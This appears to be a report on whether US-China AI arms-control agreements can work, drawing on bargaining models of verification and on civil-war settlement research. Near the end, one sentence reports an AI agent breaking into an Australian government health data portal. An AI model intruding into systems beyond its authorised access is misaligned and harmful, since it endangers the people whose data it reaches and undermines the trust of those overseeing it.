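The left side is what Brel puts at risk by arming. Arden ends the deal if the arming succeeds, which has probability λ, or if it fails and Arden notices, which has probability τ(1 − λ). Brel then loses the better terms that Arden was giving it. These terms can be worth at most S, the entire surplus, because if Arden gave Brel more, Arden would be worse off than with no deal and would break the agreement itself. Brel's incentive to comply therefore has to come from the value that the two states save by avoiding conflict. If they save very little, Arden can offer Brel only slightly better terms,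 and Brel loses little when the deal ends.

To illustrate how much the chance of detection can matter, suppose δ is 0.98, k is 0.05, W − V is 5, λ is 0.05 and S is 1. These values are invented. The temptation is then −0.05 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.195. Brel puts 0.98 × (0.05 + 0.95τ) at risk, which reaches 0.195 when τ is about 0.16. The table gives the lowest workable τ for this case and three others.

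| Case | λ | S | W − V | Lowest τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arming is slow | 0.05 | 1 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Arming is fast | 0.15 | 1 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Arming is fast, larger surplus | 0.15 | 2 | 5 | 0.23 |
| Arming is fast, smaller prize | 0.15 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.20 |

When arming becomes three times as likely to succeed in each period, Arden must be about four times as likely to detect it. Doubling the surplus almost cancels this out, because Brel then has more to lose, and so does halving the value of cheating. An agreement could make cheating less valuable by leaving both states with enough capability that one secret training run would not change the balance between them. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less when the other side has a hundred.

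### When inspections reveal too much

If Arden can't detect enough from outside, Brel can raise τ by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether Brel was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however much Brel might gain by cheating. They assume that Arden can check often, so that Brel can't arm much between checks.

Real inspectors learn other things as well. On a visit to a military base to look for banned weapons, they may also learn how to attack it. This gives rise to a second condition, which a deal with inspections must meet in addition to deterring secret cheating:

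1 + δW_A − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W_A is Arden's expected payoff from starting a conflict while its inspectors have access to Brel. The terms −k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] are Brel's expected payoff from expelling the inspectors and openly starting to arm. The 1 is the current period's benefit, which the two states have already divided. If the left side is larger than the total value available, no division of the benefits can keep both states in the deal, because one of them will always do better by leaving.

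The margin for leaks can be very small. In the fast-arming case with a surplus of 1, suppose the no-deal outcome is worth 34 to Arden and 15 to Brel, and Brel would have 20 once armed. The condition then requires W_A to be no more than about 34.3, so the deal fails if inspections improve Arden's prospects in a conflict by more than 0.3, or about 1%. If the no-deal outcome were worth only 33 to Arden, the surplus would be 2 and the limit would still be 34.3, so Arden's prospects could improve by 1.3. A larger surplus therefore both allows weaker monitoring and leaves more room for leaks.

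If Arden needs to see more than Brel can safely show, no deal with inspections will work. This is the transparency–security trade-off, and Coe and Vaynman find evidence of it in Iraq in the 1990s, in Europe between the world wars and in the Cold War.

A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence that a state is cheating. In the model, when there is no deal, Arden already knows that Brel is arming, and Brel keeps inspectors out only to avoid weakening its position in a conflict. If China or the United States rejected inspections of its data centres, its rival could not tell from the refusal alone whether it was hiding a forbidden project or protecting a legitimate secret.

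Some states also risk more than others when they allow inspections. Coe and Vaynman compare a country where civilian companies own the relevant sites and a free press reports on public affairs with one where the army runs the sites and the government controls the press. Inspectors would learn more new information in the second country. China's government keeps more secret than the American government does, so the same inspections might put it at greater risk. But if American companies run military and commercial work in the same data centres, inspections could also expose a great deal in the United States.

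### Why AI may be especially hard to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control. It considers distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need a closer look when military and civilian uses look alike, and that closer look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

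They applied these two questions to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Arms control did worst where a technology was both hard to distinguish and widely used, a combination they call the "dead zone". Five technologies fell into it for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space technology. The only agreement covering any of these five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems.

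Space weapons became harder to limit by agreement as space technology developed. Early satellites did few jobs and American intelligence could tell what they were for, so the superpowers could agree in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the 1980s, armies and businesses both relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the disclosures needed for verification could create "an unacceptable risk".

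Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the technology has few uses and is separate from most other military and industrial activity, so inspectors learn little about anything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors might steal their nuclear industry's secrets. They raised no security concerns beyond that industry, and they saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

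Frontier AI seems closer to satellites than to nuclear power. The same chips can train a commercial model or a military one, and AI is spreading through armed forces and economies. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to affect deterrence, force projection, the resources behind national power and governments' ability to understand events. An inspector who could see all these uses would learn far more than whether a state was obeying a cap on training.

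This classification is an inference. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, and five technologies are a small sample. States may also have had little reason to limit some of them, such as motor vehicles.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies the trade-off to AI and finds it most severe where permitted and prohibited work share a facility. It also warns that an AI race might give the winner a lasting monopoly, which in Coe and Vaynman's terms would make W − V very large. In the fast-arming example with a surplus of 1, even certain detection would not deter Brel if W − V exceeded about 7. To deter Brel, Arden would have to check more often, so that Brel had less chance of succeeding between checks, or the two states would have to find a larger surplus.

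NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, goes further and calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the real competition is over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. It also thinks that a slowdown would help China, which would try to speed up while others slowed down. The first objection is convincing against a limit on AI as a whole, but less so against a limit on inputs, because inspectors can count chips and factories, though not talent. The second assumes that China could cheat without being caught, which depends on verification.

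How hard AI is to inspect therefore depends partly on what an agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which takes large, conspicuous plants, with a ban on turning existing material into bombs, which a state could do quickly at many military bases. A cap on very large training runs resembles the first ban because such runs need many chips in a few places. A ban on research into better algorithms resembles the second because a small team could do it in an ordinary office. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict both large training runs and algorithm research, and its research rules would probably be much harder to check without exposing other secrets.

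A lighter verification scheme might reveal less. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, concludes from a study of arms control that rules based on AI capabilities are most feasible with less intrusive verification. But light checks provide little transparency (a low τ), which in Coe and Vaynman's model is enough only when cheating is slow or brings little advantage. Governments could probably agree on such checks soonest for the limits that matter least to their security.

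### What states need, and what they merely ask for

These theories support the participation claim partly because they assume it. In each model, a rational state rejects any deal that leaves it worse off than having none. The models are useful mainly for what follows from that assumption. One such result is that two states can both stand to gain from an agreement and still fail to reach it, because one of them can't trust the other or can't safely prove its own compliance.

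The assumption is also a simplification. Fearon deliberately left out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while their citizens suffer for it. A president might likewise try to win an election by signing an AI treaty that weakened the country, or reject a good one to please chip companies. The participation claim would then hold for the leader but not for the state.

The theories do not support the concession claim, that a state will join only if the others grant its demands. Coe and Vaynman's conditions do not refer to what Brel asked for. Arden could persuade Brel to join by offering better terms of some other kind, or by verifying compliance in a way that reveals fewer secrets, which would make Brel safer inside the deal without any concession on chips.

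Pressure that worsens Brel's alternative could also bring it into a deal, but gives Brel a stronger motive to cheat if it can escape the pressure by arming. In the fast-arming case that needed a τ of 0.65, suppose Arden's sanctions lower what Brel can expect without a deal by 1. The surplus rises to 2. If Brel could escape the sanctions by arming, the value of cheating also rises, from 5 to 6. The lowest workable τ then falls to about 0.32, compared with 0.23 if only the surplus had grown.

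Granting Brel's demand for Arden's chips could even make a deal impossible. Suppose Brel's chance of a successful breakout in each period is 0.05 without the chips and 0.15 with them, and nothing else changes. Arden could enforce the cap by catching 16% of unfinished attempts if it withheld the chips, but would need to catch 65% after supplying them. If it could catch only half, supplying the chips would make the agreement fail.

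## What do civil war settlements show about parties whose demands are not met?

Civil wars provide some evidence of how often real parties settle for less than they demand, which bargaining models can't show. Governments and rebels have signed dozens of settlements since the 1980s, usually without getting everything they fought for, and researchers have recorded which settlements lasted.

Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* found that negotiations ended 55% of interstate wars between 1940 and 1990 but only 20% of civil wars. Most of the other civil wars ended with one side's surrender, expulsion or destruction. Rebels and governments may refuse to settle because the terms give them too little, or because they don't believe the other side will honour the terms once they disarm. Better terms should solve the first problem, but a party that doesn't trust the other side could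 refuse even when the terms give it everything it asked for.

### More veto players, longer wars

*Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars* (Cunningham, 2011) studies more than 200 civil wars since the Second World War. Cunningham counts a party as a veto player if it has its own preferences about the outcome, a cohesive organisation and the military strength to keep fighting alone. A civil war normally has at least two veto players, the government and a rebel group, and some have several rebel armies.

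Cunningham found that a war with four veto players was nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. The average lengths of these wars may differ by a smaller factor. Suppose 10% of wars with two veto players last thirteen years, and 40% of wars with four do. If a war's chance of ending stays the same from year to year, the average lengths are about 5.6 and 14 years, a factor of 2.5.

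Extra veto players can prolong a war by leaving fewer deals that everyone would accept. Suppose a government would give a rebel group's region up to 60% of oil revenue rather than go on fighting, and the rebels would accept as little as 40%. Any share from 40% to 60% could then end the war. If a second rebel group insists on at least 55%, the range shrinks to between 55% and 60%. If a neighbouring state can also block any share above 50%, no acceptable deal is left. But a further group that would accept as little as 35% doesn't change the range. The effect depends on what the extra party wants, and Cunningham found some support for the prediction that wars last longer when veto players have more extreme preferences.

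Information is also harder to get when a war has more than two sides. When two armies fight, each learns something about the other's strength and can adjust its terms. Four armies form six pairs, and a battle between one pair reveals little about the other five.

Parties may also hold out for far more than they need, because once everyone else has signed, peace depends on the last party's signature. If every group hopes to be last, nobody signs. Meanwhile, alliances shift, and terms that suited earlier coalitions may no longer suit anyone.

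These mechanisms have different implications for the claims about AI agreements. When no acceptable deal exists, a settlement is possible only if the parties blocking it get better terms or lose the power to block. But hidden information and holding out can prolong a war even when there is a deal that every party would prefer to fighting. The link between veto players and long wars therefore doesn't show that unmet demands prolonged the wars.

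### Rwanda and Burundi

To test whether these mechanisms were at work, Cunningham compared negotiations in two neighbouring countries. In Rwanda, the government fought a single rebel army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, from 1990. The two sides began negotiating early and used the fighting to judge how much each would have to concede. In 1993 they signed a power-sharing settlement, the Arusha Accords.

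Burundi's war, which Cunningham dates from 1991 to 2008, involved several rebel groups. The parties fought for years before they negotiated, and it took another decade of talks before all the significant rebel groups left the conflict. The United States Institute of Peace's *Making Peace After Genocide* (2011) describes mediation led first by the United Nations, then by Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's former president, and then by Nelson Mandela. Cunningham attributes the delay to holding out, hidden information and shifting alliances, as his theory predicts.

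Rwanda reached a peace agreement quickly, but Hutu extremists rejected it. In 1994 they launched a genocide that killed more than 800,000 people in less than three months, according to *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000). President Juvénal Habyarimana had signed the agreement but did not carry it out, partly because he feared that his own followers would attack him. The CDR, an extremist party that included former members of his regime, opposed the agreement from outside the peace process. The United Nations threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless Habyarimana complied. This put pressure on him but also encouraged the CDR, which wanted the peacekeepers gone.

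Storey argues in *Structural violence and the struggle for state power in Rwanda* that the Arusha process itself made matters worse by heightening tensions within the elite. If so, bringing the CDR into the negotiations might have helped, or might only have made the conflict come sooner. The CDR objected to sharing power with the rebels at all, so it is hard to see what concession could have satisfied it without destroying the settlement.

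The comparison supports Cunningham's account of why agreements are harder to reach with more parties. It also shows that a short negotiation is weak evidence of whether an agreement will last. Only two armies were fighting in Rwanda, and counting them would have missed the faction that did most to wreck the peace. An analyst can make the same mistake by asking whether "the government" is satisfied with a deal, because some of the people who run the army or the security services may not be.

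### Outside states with their own agendas

Foreign governments often join civil wars by sending troops, weapons or money. In *Blocking Resolution*, Cunningham (2010) pointed out that many do so with an independent agenda, such as weakening a neighbour or pursuing their own rebels across the border. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that they intervened to help one side win or to promote negotiations. Cunningham found that interventions with an independent agenda made wars substantially longer, and that their effect was much larger than that of interventions in general. In his view, they largely explain why earlier studies found that outside intervention prolongs wars.

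Cunningham gives two reasons. A state with its own agenda is another actor that must approve any settlement. It also has less incentive to negotiate than the local parties do, because it suffers less from the fighting and expects to gain less from a deal.

In Fearon's $100 example, each party loses $20 from fighting and would settle for anything above $30. If one party is a rebel group, it may have a foreign backer that cares equally about the prize but loses only $2 from fighting. That backer would hold out for $48. It can therefore block deals that the rebels would welcome, provided the rebels need its support or it can continue the war alone.

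Cunningham measured such effects with Cox regression, a standard method for studying how long things last. The rate at which ongoing wars end at any given time is called the hazard, and the regression estimates how much a given feature, such as a foreign backer with its own agenda, multiplies that rate. This multiplier is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means that wars with the feature end at half the rate of otherwise similar wars. The method requires no assumption about whether wars become easier or harder to end as they go on, and it can include wars that were still under way when the data stopped.

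### When rival states back opposite sides

More recently, *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention* (Han and Keskin, 2025) examines how foreign backers were connected in civil wars from 1975 to 2017. Foreign states intervened in 145 of 187 episodes, and in 66 of them both sides had foreign support. For each year of each war, the paper counts the pairs of states that supported opposite sides. If three states back the government and two back the rebels, there are six such pairs.

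Each additional pair of opposing foreign states reduced the rate at which wars ended by about 10.5%. If the two states were already international rivals, the reduction was 29%. Foreign support for only one side had no clear effect. The table applies these estimates to a war that would last five years on average if no foreign states opposed each other in it. The five-year figure is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that the rate at which wars end is constant over time.

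| Pairs of opposed backers | Average length if the pairs are not rivals | Average length if the pairs are rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 5.6 years | 7 years |
| 2 | 6.2 years | 9.9 years |
| 4 | 7.8 years | 20 years |

These estimates can't hold for very large numbers of backers. In 2014, 50 countries supported the Afghan government and four supported the Taliban, which makes 200 pairs of opposing backers. At 10.5% per pair, the war would have had almost no chance of ending, but it ended seven years later, when the Taliban took Kabul.

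Conflicts with more opposed pairs also tend to have more backers in total, so Han and Keskin checked whether the number of backers explained the result and found that it explained only part of it. Holding other things equal, an extra backer reduced the rate at which conflicts ended by about 3%, and an extra opposed pair reduced it by about 8%. Opposition between outside states therefore seems to matter more than the number of states involved.

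It is less clear that rival backers prolong civil wars because their demands are unmet. Han and Keskin did not measure what any backer wanted. They think rivals do so because each conceals how much support it is giving and doubts that the other will stop. A settlement could satisfy both rivals' interests and still fail for these reasons.

The kind of foreign support also matters. Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed (2017) found in *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination* that wars were less likely to end when foreigners gave rebels money and guns. A government can see what foreign troops are doing, but it can't easily tell how much stronger a transfer of money will make its enemy, so it doesn't know how much to concede. Peace Science Digest's *External Support and Civil War Termination*, which summarises the study, reports that wars in which foreign troops fought for the rebels were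 shorter. An outside state with its own goals can therefore prolong a war or shorten it, perhaps by helping its side win.

### Whether signed agreements last when outside states like them

Research on how long wars last bears only indirectly on agreements, because it mostly concerns the period before anyone has signed. In *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements*, Ogutcu-Fu examined whether agreements lasted longer when the foreign states that had supported the warring parties were satisfied with the result. The study covers 98 agreements from 44 conflicts, signed between 1985 and 2004, of which 58 (59%) failed.

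A government's satisfaction cannot be observed directly, so Ogutcu-Fu inferred it from how much each foreign state traded with the country after the agreement and how friendly or hostile its reported actions were, on a scale from −10 to 8.3. Each extra point of average friendliness reduced the risk of failure by about 17%, while each extra point of divergence in the foreign states' behaviour raised it by about 18%. One point is a large change, since the average scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.8.

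The estimates varied more with trade. In an agreement's third year, the estimated failure rate was 0.26 if the former backers did not trade with the country and 0.07 if their trade with it averaged $191 million a year.

This is the most direct statistical evidence that outside states can undermine a signed agreement they dislike. But companies also trade more with a country when they expect peace to last, so peace may explain the trade rather than the other way round. Ogutcu-Fu tested for a different problem, that the same unmeasured conditions might both lead states to intervene and make agreements fragile, and found no sign of it. In those tests, however, only one of the four measures of satisfaction, divergence in trade, still had a statistically significant effect on whether agreements survived for four years.

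The number of foreign backers had no significant effect on how long agreements lasted. This is some evidence against the unanimity claim, which implies that each additional state with its own goals makes an agreement more fragile. Many states that are content with the terms may do less harm than two that disagree.

### Agreements that left out armed groups

Many scholars and mediators have argued that a peace agreement should include every armed group, because those left out will destroy it. Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, tested this claim on 82 agreements signed in 40 conflicts between 1989 and 2003. Earlier statistical studies had mostly treated the rebels as a single side. Nilsson instead tracked the fighting between the government and each rebel group separately, so she could see who had broken the peace.

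Leaving a rebel group out of a settlement had no detectable effect on whether the signatories kept the peace with one another, even when the excluded group kept fighting. But peace in the country as a whole was less likely, because groups outside the agreement were more likely to fight than those inside it.

Nilsson's explanation is that signatories usually know which groups have not signed. A government that makes peace with one group while another fights on has already decided that the deal is worth having even if that fighting continues. It expects the other group's attacks, so they give it little reason to resume fighting the group that signed.

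The same explanation limits what the result can show, because if an excluded group was strong enough to make a deal worthless, the others probably never signed one, and the case would not appear in the data. Nilsson's finding therefore shows only that negotiators can sometimes leave out a party with unmet demands, not that they can leave out any party they like. The sample is also rather small for ruling out an effect, especially as nine of the agreements came from Chad.

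*Peace for Our Time* similarly argues that power-sharing often prevents renewed large-scale fighting between a government and the rebels who sign, but that excluded groups fight on, factions split off and new rebel movements appear. People living where those groups operate get little benefit from the settlement.

The evidence on power-sharing is mixed. Nilsson found that agreements with it were more likely to last, while Ogutcu-Fu found no significant effect. If the concession claim were a good general guide, the results would probably be clearer, since a share of power is one of the main things rebels demand.

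### Which spoilers can be satisfied

A dissatisfied group that is able to attack an agreement may still choose not to. Stedman argues that its choice depends largely on its goals, and he divides spoilers into three types. A limited spoiler has fixed aims, such as safety for its followers or a share of power. It may make great sacrifices for these aims, but others can bring it into a settlement by granting them. A greedy spoiler's aims grow when pursuing them is easy and shrink when it is dangerous, so concessions work only if something also stops the group from demanding more. A total spoiler wants all the power and signs agreements only to gain an advantage. Stedman thinks others have to defeat it or make it too weak to do much damage.

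Concessions work well only with limited spoilers. Giving a greedy spoiler what it wants may encourage it to make more demands, and a total spoiler can use concessions to prepare for the next war. Stedman nevertheless found that international mediators used inducement so often that it had become their "default mode", and that they gave little thought to which type of spoiler they were dealing with.

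Inducement worked in Mozambique. The rebel movement RENAMO delayed carrying out its commitments and threatened to boycott the elections. The United Nations met its costly demands in 1993 and 1994, and RENAMO took part in the elections, lost, and disarmed. It never got the control of the country it had fought for, but it got enough to make life as an opposition party preferable to more war, which is roughly what the participation claim predicts.

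In Cambodia, the communist Khmer Rouge signed a peace agreement in 1991 but then refused to demobilise its soldiers and boycotted the elections. The United Nations held the elections anyway. Stedman calls this the "departing train" strategy, in which the peace process goes ahead on schedule without any party that refuses to join. The process survived resistance from a well-armed group whose demands had not been met, which counts against the unanimity claim. However, the strategy may need enough force to protect those who do take part.

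The rebel movement UNITA in Angola also signed an agreement in 1991. After it lost the election the following year, its leader, Jonas Savimbi, took the country back to war, and about 300,000 people died. In 1991 it would have been hard to predict that UNITA would return to war and RENAMO would not, since RENAMO's reputation was so bad that people called it the "Khmer Rouge of Africa". Stedman stresses that a group's type is hard to diagnose. If analysts can identify the type only after seeing whether the group accepted peace, the typology explains no more than the participation claim does when analysts infer a state's interests from its signature.

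The political scientists Greenhill and Major argued in 2007 that a group's ability to gain by fighting is a better guide to its behavior than its supposed character. The contrast between Angola and Mozambique fits this view too. According to Ogutcu-Fu, UNITA could pay for a new war by selling diamonds, and the United States and South Africa went on funding it in the early 1990s. RENAMO had lost its American funding by the end of the 1980s, and Kenya and Malawi, which had also supported it, helped bring it to the negotiating table.

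Ogutcu-Fu gives the change in American policy much of the credit for the lasting peace Angola reached in 2002. By then the United States was mediating between the two sides and helping to enforce sanctions on diamonds. But government soldiers had killed Savimbi in February 2002, weeks before the final agreement. His death changed UNITA's leadership, and Stedman thinks such a change can turn a total spoiler into a limited one. UNITA was also close to military defeat when he died. The Angolan case alone therefore can't show whether motive, opportunity or the interests of outside states best explains the peace.

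### Guarantees as well as terms

Walter argues that negotiated settlements are rare because of a commitment problem. A rebel army that disarms loses its protection against a government that cheats. Walter found that negotiations between 1940 and 1990 always succeeded if an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the parties' original goals, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed without such a guarantee.

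*Civil War Termination* (2013) models a government and rebels who can agree to share power at any time, but who both know that one side will probably end up with complete control and eliminate the other. Suppose that the rebels value control at 100 and elimination at −100, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. An offer of half the cabinet seats is then worth 0 to them, so they will refuse it if they value continued fighting at 10. Extra seats help only if they improve the rebels' chances of surviving, but a foreign force that prevents either side from seizing control could make the original offer acceptable.

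If Walter's finding is causal, it is strong evidence against the concession claim. Parties with very different goals made peace once an outside power protected them, without first getting what they had fought for. But outside powers may offer guarantees mainly where the parties are already close to a settlement, since few governments want to send soldiers into a war that is likely to resume. That would make guarantees look more effective than they are.

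Walter's data also end before the failures in Angola and Rwanda, where the United Nations had sent missions to oversee the agreements. One could reasonably reply that neither mission was strong enough to count as a guarantee, but the theory would be impossible to refute if analysts called a guarantee strong only when peace held.

Later statistical work supports a weaker version of Walter's finding. In Ogutcu-Fu's data, agreements that provided for peacekeepers lasted longer, even after accounting for the behaviour of foreign backers. Nilsson found less encouraging results for peacekeepers from outside the United Nations.

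Stedman objects to explanations that treat fear as the only reason for breaking an agreement. Protection can reassure a group that fights because it is afraid, but it does not satisfy a group that wants all the power, though it may give that group's opponents time to prepare.

### Cause and effect

Foreign states choose which wars to enter. If they tend to enter wars that would have been hard to end anyway, those wars will last longer than others even if intervention has no effect. A long war also gives more states time to join and rebel groups more time to split, so a war's length may explain its number of veto players.

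Yearly data help with part of this problem. Han and Keskin count a war's backers year by year, so a war that attracts ten foreign states in its eighth year isn't recorded as having had ten in its first. But yearly counts can't rule out that states join when they expect a war to continue.

An older study, *External interventions and the duration of civil wars*, used a statistical model to predict how likely intervention was in each war, then compared how long wars lasted using those predictions instead of actual interventions. Wars in which intervention was predicted to be more likely still lasted longer. This makes it less likely that the pattern arises entirely because states join wars that have already dragged on. However, whatever makes a country attractive to intervene in, such as its location or resources, might also prolong its wars directly.

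Wars can end without an agreement, so the length of a war does not show whether an agreement failed. Han and Keskin treat a war as over when it causes fewer than 25 battle deaths in a year, whether the parties signed a settlement or one of them won. In the Republic of the Congo in 1997, Angola supported the rebels while France and several neighbouring states supported the president. The rebels won within months, without needing the losing side's consent or meeting its demands, but duration data count this simply as a short war with opposed foreign backers. Statistics that combine victories with settlements can therefore understate or overstate how much a dissatisfied party obstructs an agreement.

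None of the statistical studies recorded, before the outcome was known, what each party would have accepted. Cunningham counted parties able to block a settlement, Han and Keskin counted opposed backers, and Ogutcu-Fu inferred whether parties were satisfied from their later behaviour. The evidence that parties settle for less than they demand comes mainly from case histories such as Mozambique's, which researchers interpreted after they knew the outcome. These cases also concern armed groups whose members could be killed if they signed, so the findings may not apply to governments negotiating over AI.

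## How do AI talks differ from ending a war?

The United States and China are not fighting each other, and neither would have to disband its army to sign an AI agreement. Findings about civil wars therefore apply to AI talks only where the reasons behind them also hold. Some of the differences make unmet interests a bigger obstacle to agreement, and others a smaller one.

### Learning about a rival without fighting

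Wagner (2000) pointed out in *Bargaining and War* that nearly all wars end because the states involved agree to stop, not because they cannot keep fighting. He concluded that fighting is part of the bargaining rather than an alternative to it.

*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models a war in which two states take turns proposing how to divide some benefit, and fight a battle whenever one rejects a proposal. If both know the odds of winning a battle, they settle at once. If only one does, the other may prefer to fight for a while, because it doesn't yet know how much it has to concede.

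Battles provide information that is hard to fake. Suppose Arden, the leading AI power in the earlier invented example, is at war with Brel and thinks Brel is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong Brel would win 70% of battles and a weak one 30%. If Brel wins three in a row, Arden should raise its estimate that Brel is strong from 50% to 93%. Arden can never be certain, because a weak army sometimes wins by luck.

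Offers and refusals also provide information, but states can use them to bluff. Slantchev at first concluded that they would reveal an opponent's strength within three rounds. After correcting an error in the proof, Slantchev (2006) found that a patient state of moderate strength may make offers it knows its opponent will refuse, just as a strong state would. In the model in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007), a rebel group that accepts an offer shows that it is weak, and the government may then offer less. Fearon thinks this helps to explain why combatants often go for long periods without exchanging serious offers.

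AI rivals learn about each other from model releases, benchmark scores and espionage rather than from battles. Developers choose which models to release and can train them for particular tests. Suppose Brel would get a top score with 70% of its releases if it were strong, and with 60% if it were weak but prepared for the test. Three top scores in a row should then raise Arden's estimate of the chance that Brel is strong from 50% to only 61%. Spies may learn more than this. Rivals can also examine a model that a developer publishes in full, but they still don't learn what the developer has kept back.

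Refusing to compromise also reveals less about a state's strength in AI talks than in war. Slantchev argues that fighting is convincing largely because it drains a state's resources, so a weak state can't keep it up for long. A state that refuses to slow AI development gives up little in the short term, whether it is strong or weak.

In Slantchev's model, strong states want to reveal their strength, while weaker ones benefit from uncertainty. In AI, even the leader has a reason to hide its capabilities, since a rival might copy them.

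These differences make unmet interests a bigger obstacle in AI talks. Warring states can settle once they roughly agree on how likely each outcome is, even if neither expects to lose. AI rivals may keep disagreeing about who is ahead and which of each other's demands reflect a real need.

### Little pressure to settle

Zartman (2001), in *The Timing of Peace Initiatives*, argued that parties settle when they can no longer get a satisfactory result by acting alone. Zartman calls this a mutually hurting stalemate, in which neither side can escalate to victory and the deadlock hurts both. In *Ripeness revisited* (Zartman, 2007), the moment is "ripe" for negotiation only if both sides also see a way out, meaning they think a deal is possible and expect the other side to return concessions. Ripeness depends on what the parties perceive, so a deadlock that looks hopeless to outsiders has no effect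 until the parties see it that way too.

The AI race doesn't fit this description, because the American and Chinese governments both seem to think they still have ways to get what they want alone. In Shenzhen, Trump credited AI with "extraordinary prosperity and growth" and promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, attribute the rapid growth of American and Chinese investment to AI's potential to amplify a state's power. American officials expect to stay ahead, while McGuire, as reported by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

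In Fearon's example, two parties can divide $100 or fight over it. Each has an even chance of winning and would lose $20 by fighting, so each would accept anything above $30. If fighting cost nothing, each would insist on $50, which leaves only one possible division. If each earned $10 from the contest, each would want $60, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. Similarly, a state that profits from the AI race may be better off rejecting terms that a state at war might accept.

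Fear of a future disaster can sometimes replace present pain as a reason to negotiate. Zartman's main example is South Africa, where the government and its opponents negotiated from 1990 to 1994 because both saw a catastrophe coming, not because of the casualties they had already suffered. Fear of nuclear war may have had a similar effect. Finke cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war, and argues that beliefs like this persuaded governments to accept inspections they would otherwise have found too intrusive.

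However, Zartman considers prevention unpromising in general, because a conflict that hasn't begun to hurt the parties is hard to make ripe for negotiation. Governments may also be content with what Zartman calls a "soft, stable, self-serving stalemate", which requires no risky decisions. The AI accidents of 2026 made the danger more visible, but the two governments have agreed only on a dialogue, an incident channel and human involvement in military decisions, none of which limits AI development.

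Pressure alone wouldn't be enough for a lasting agreement. Zartman argues that parties who sign only to escape a painful deadlock tend to abandon the deal once they think they can win, as happened in Vietnam between 1973 and 1975. A lasting settlement has to meet the parties' needs better than the existing situation does. This supports the participation claim. But Zartman admits that the definition is partly circular, since analysts can confirm that terms were attractive enough only after the parties accept them.

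In one respect, AI talks need fewer concessions than peace talks. Zartman describes a civil war settlement as a trade in which rebels give up violence and the government shares power with them or addresses their grievances. Rebels rarely disarm without getting something in return. Two AI powers can trade restraint for restraint, so in principle neither has to grant the other's political demands. But if one of them is ahead, equal restraint isn't worth the same to both.

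### Costs that no state can be sure of escaping

Cunningham argued that foreign states can prolong a civil war partly because they suffer less from the fighting than the local parties do. But if developers lost control of a powerful AI system, no state could be sure of escaping the consequences. For example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal, even though Australia is not a leading AI power.

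A shared danger gives every state a reason to value an agreement, which makes unmet interests less of an obstacle. It gives a state much less reason to stop on its own. The numbers in the table below are invented and assume that a catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing.

| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Value to Brel without a catastrophe | Expected value to Brel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0% | 60 | 60 |
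| Both race | 30% | 60 | 42 |
| Only Brel races | 20% | 100 | 80 |
| Only Arden races | 20% | 20 | 16 |

Brel does better by racing whether Arden stops (80 rather than 60) or races (42 rather than 16). If Arden's values are the same, both will race, although both would prefer the 60 they could get by stopping together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Zartman describes a hurting stalemate as the point when the parties stop seeing their conflict as a prisoner's dilemma and start seeing it as a game of chicken, in which each would rather give in than continue if the other won't stop.

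Surrendering in a war usually ends the fighting and its costs, but a state that drops out of an AI race still faces the danger created by whoever continues, and it loses the benefits of racing. Brel would prefer stopping alone only if the chance of catastrophe when both race exceeded 73%. If Arden racing alone were as dangerous as both racing, Brel would not prefer stopping alone at any level of danger. The shared danger therefore strengthens the case for limits that bind both sides, but gives neither much reason to give way first.

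The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a similar trap with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match humans at most intellectual tasks. It says Washington and Beijing are in a "suicide region", where both know that AGI is unsafe but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. The article may overstate how far the two governments agree about the danger, since Trump sees little of it.

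If an agreement froze the American lead or cut chip sales, some countries would lose much more than others. Even if they all feared catastrophe, they would have to agree on how to divide those losses.

### No ceasefire line to watch

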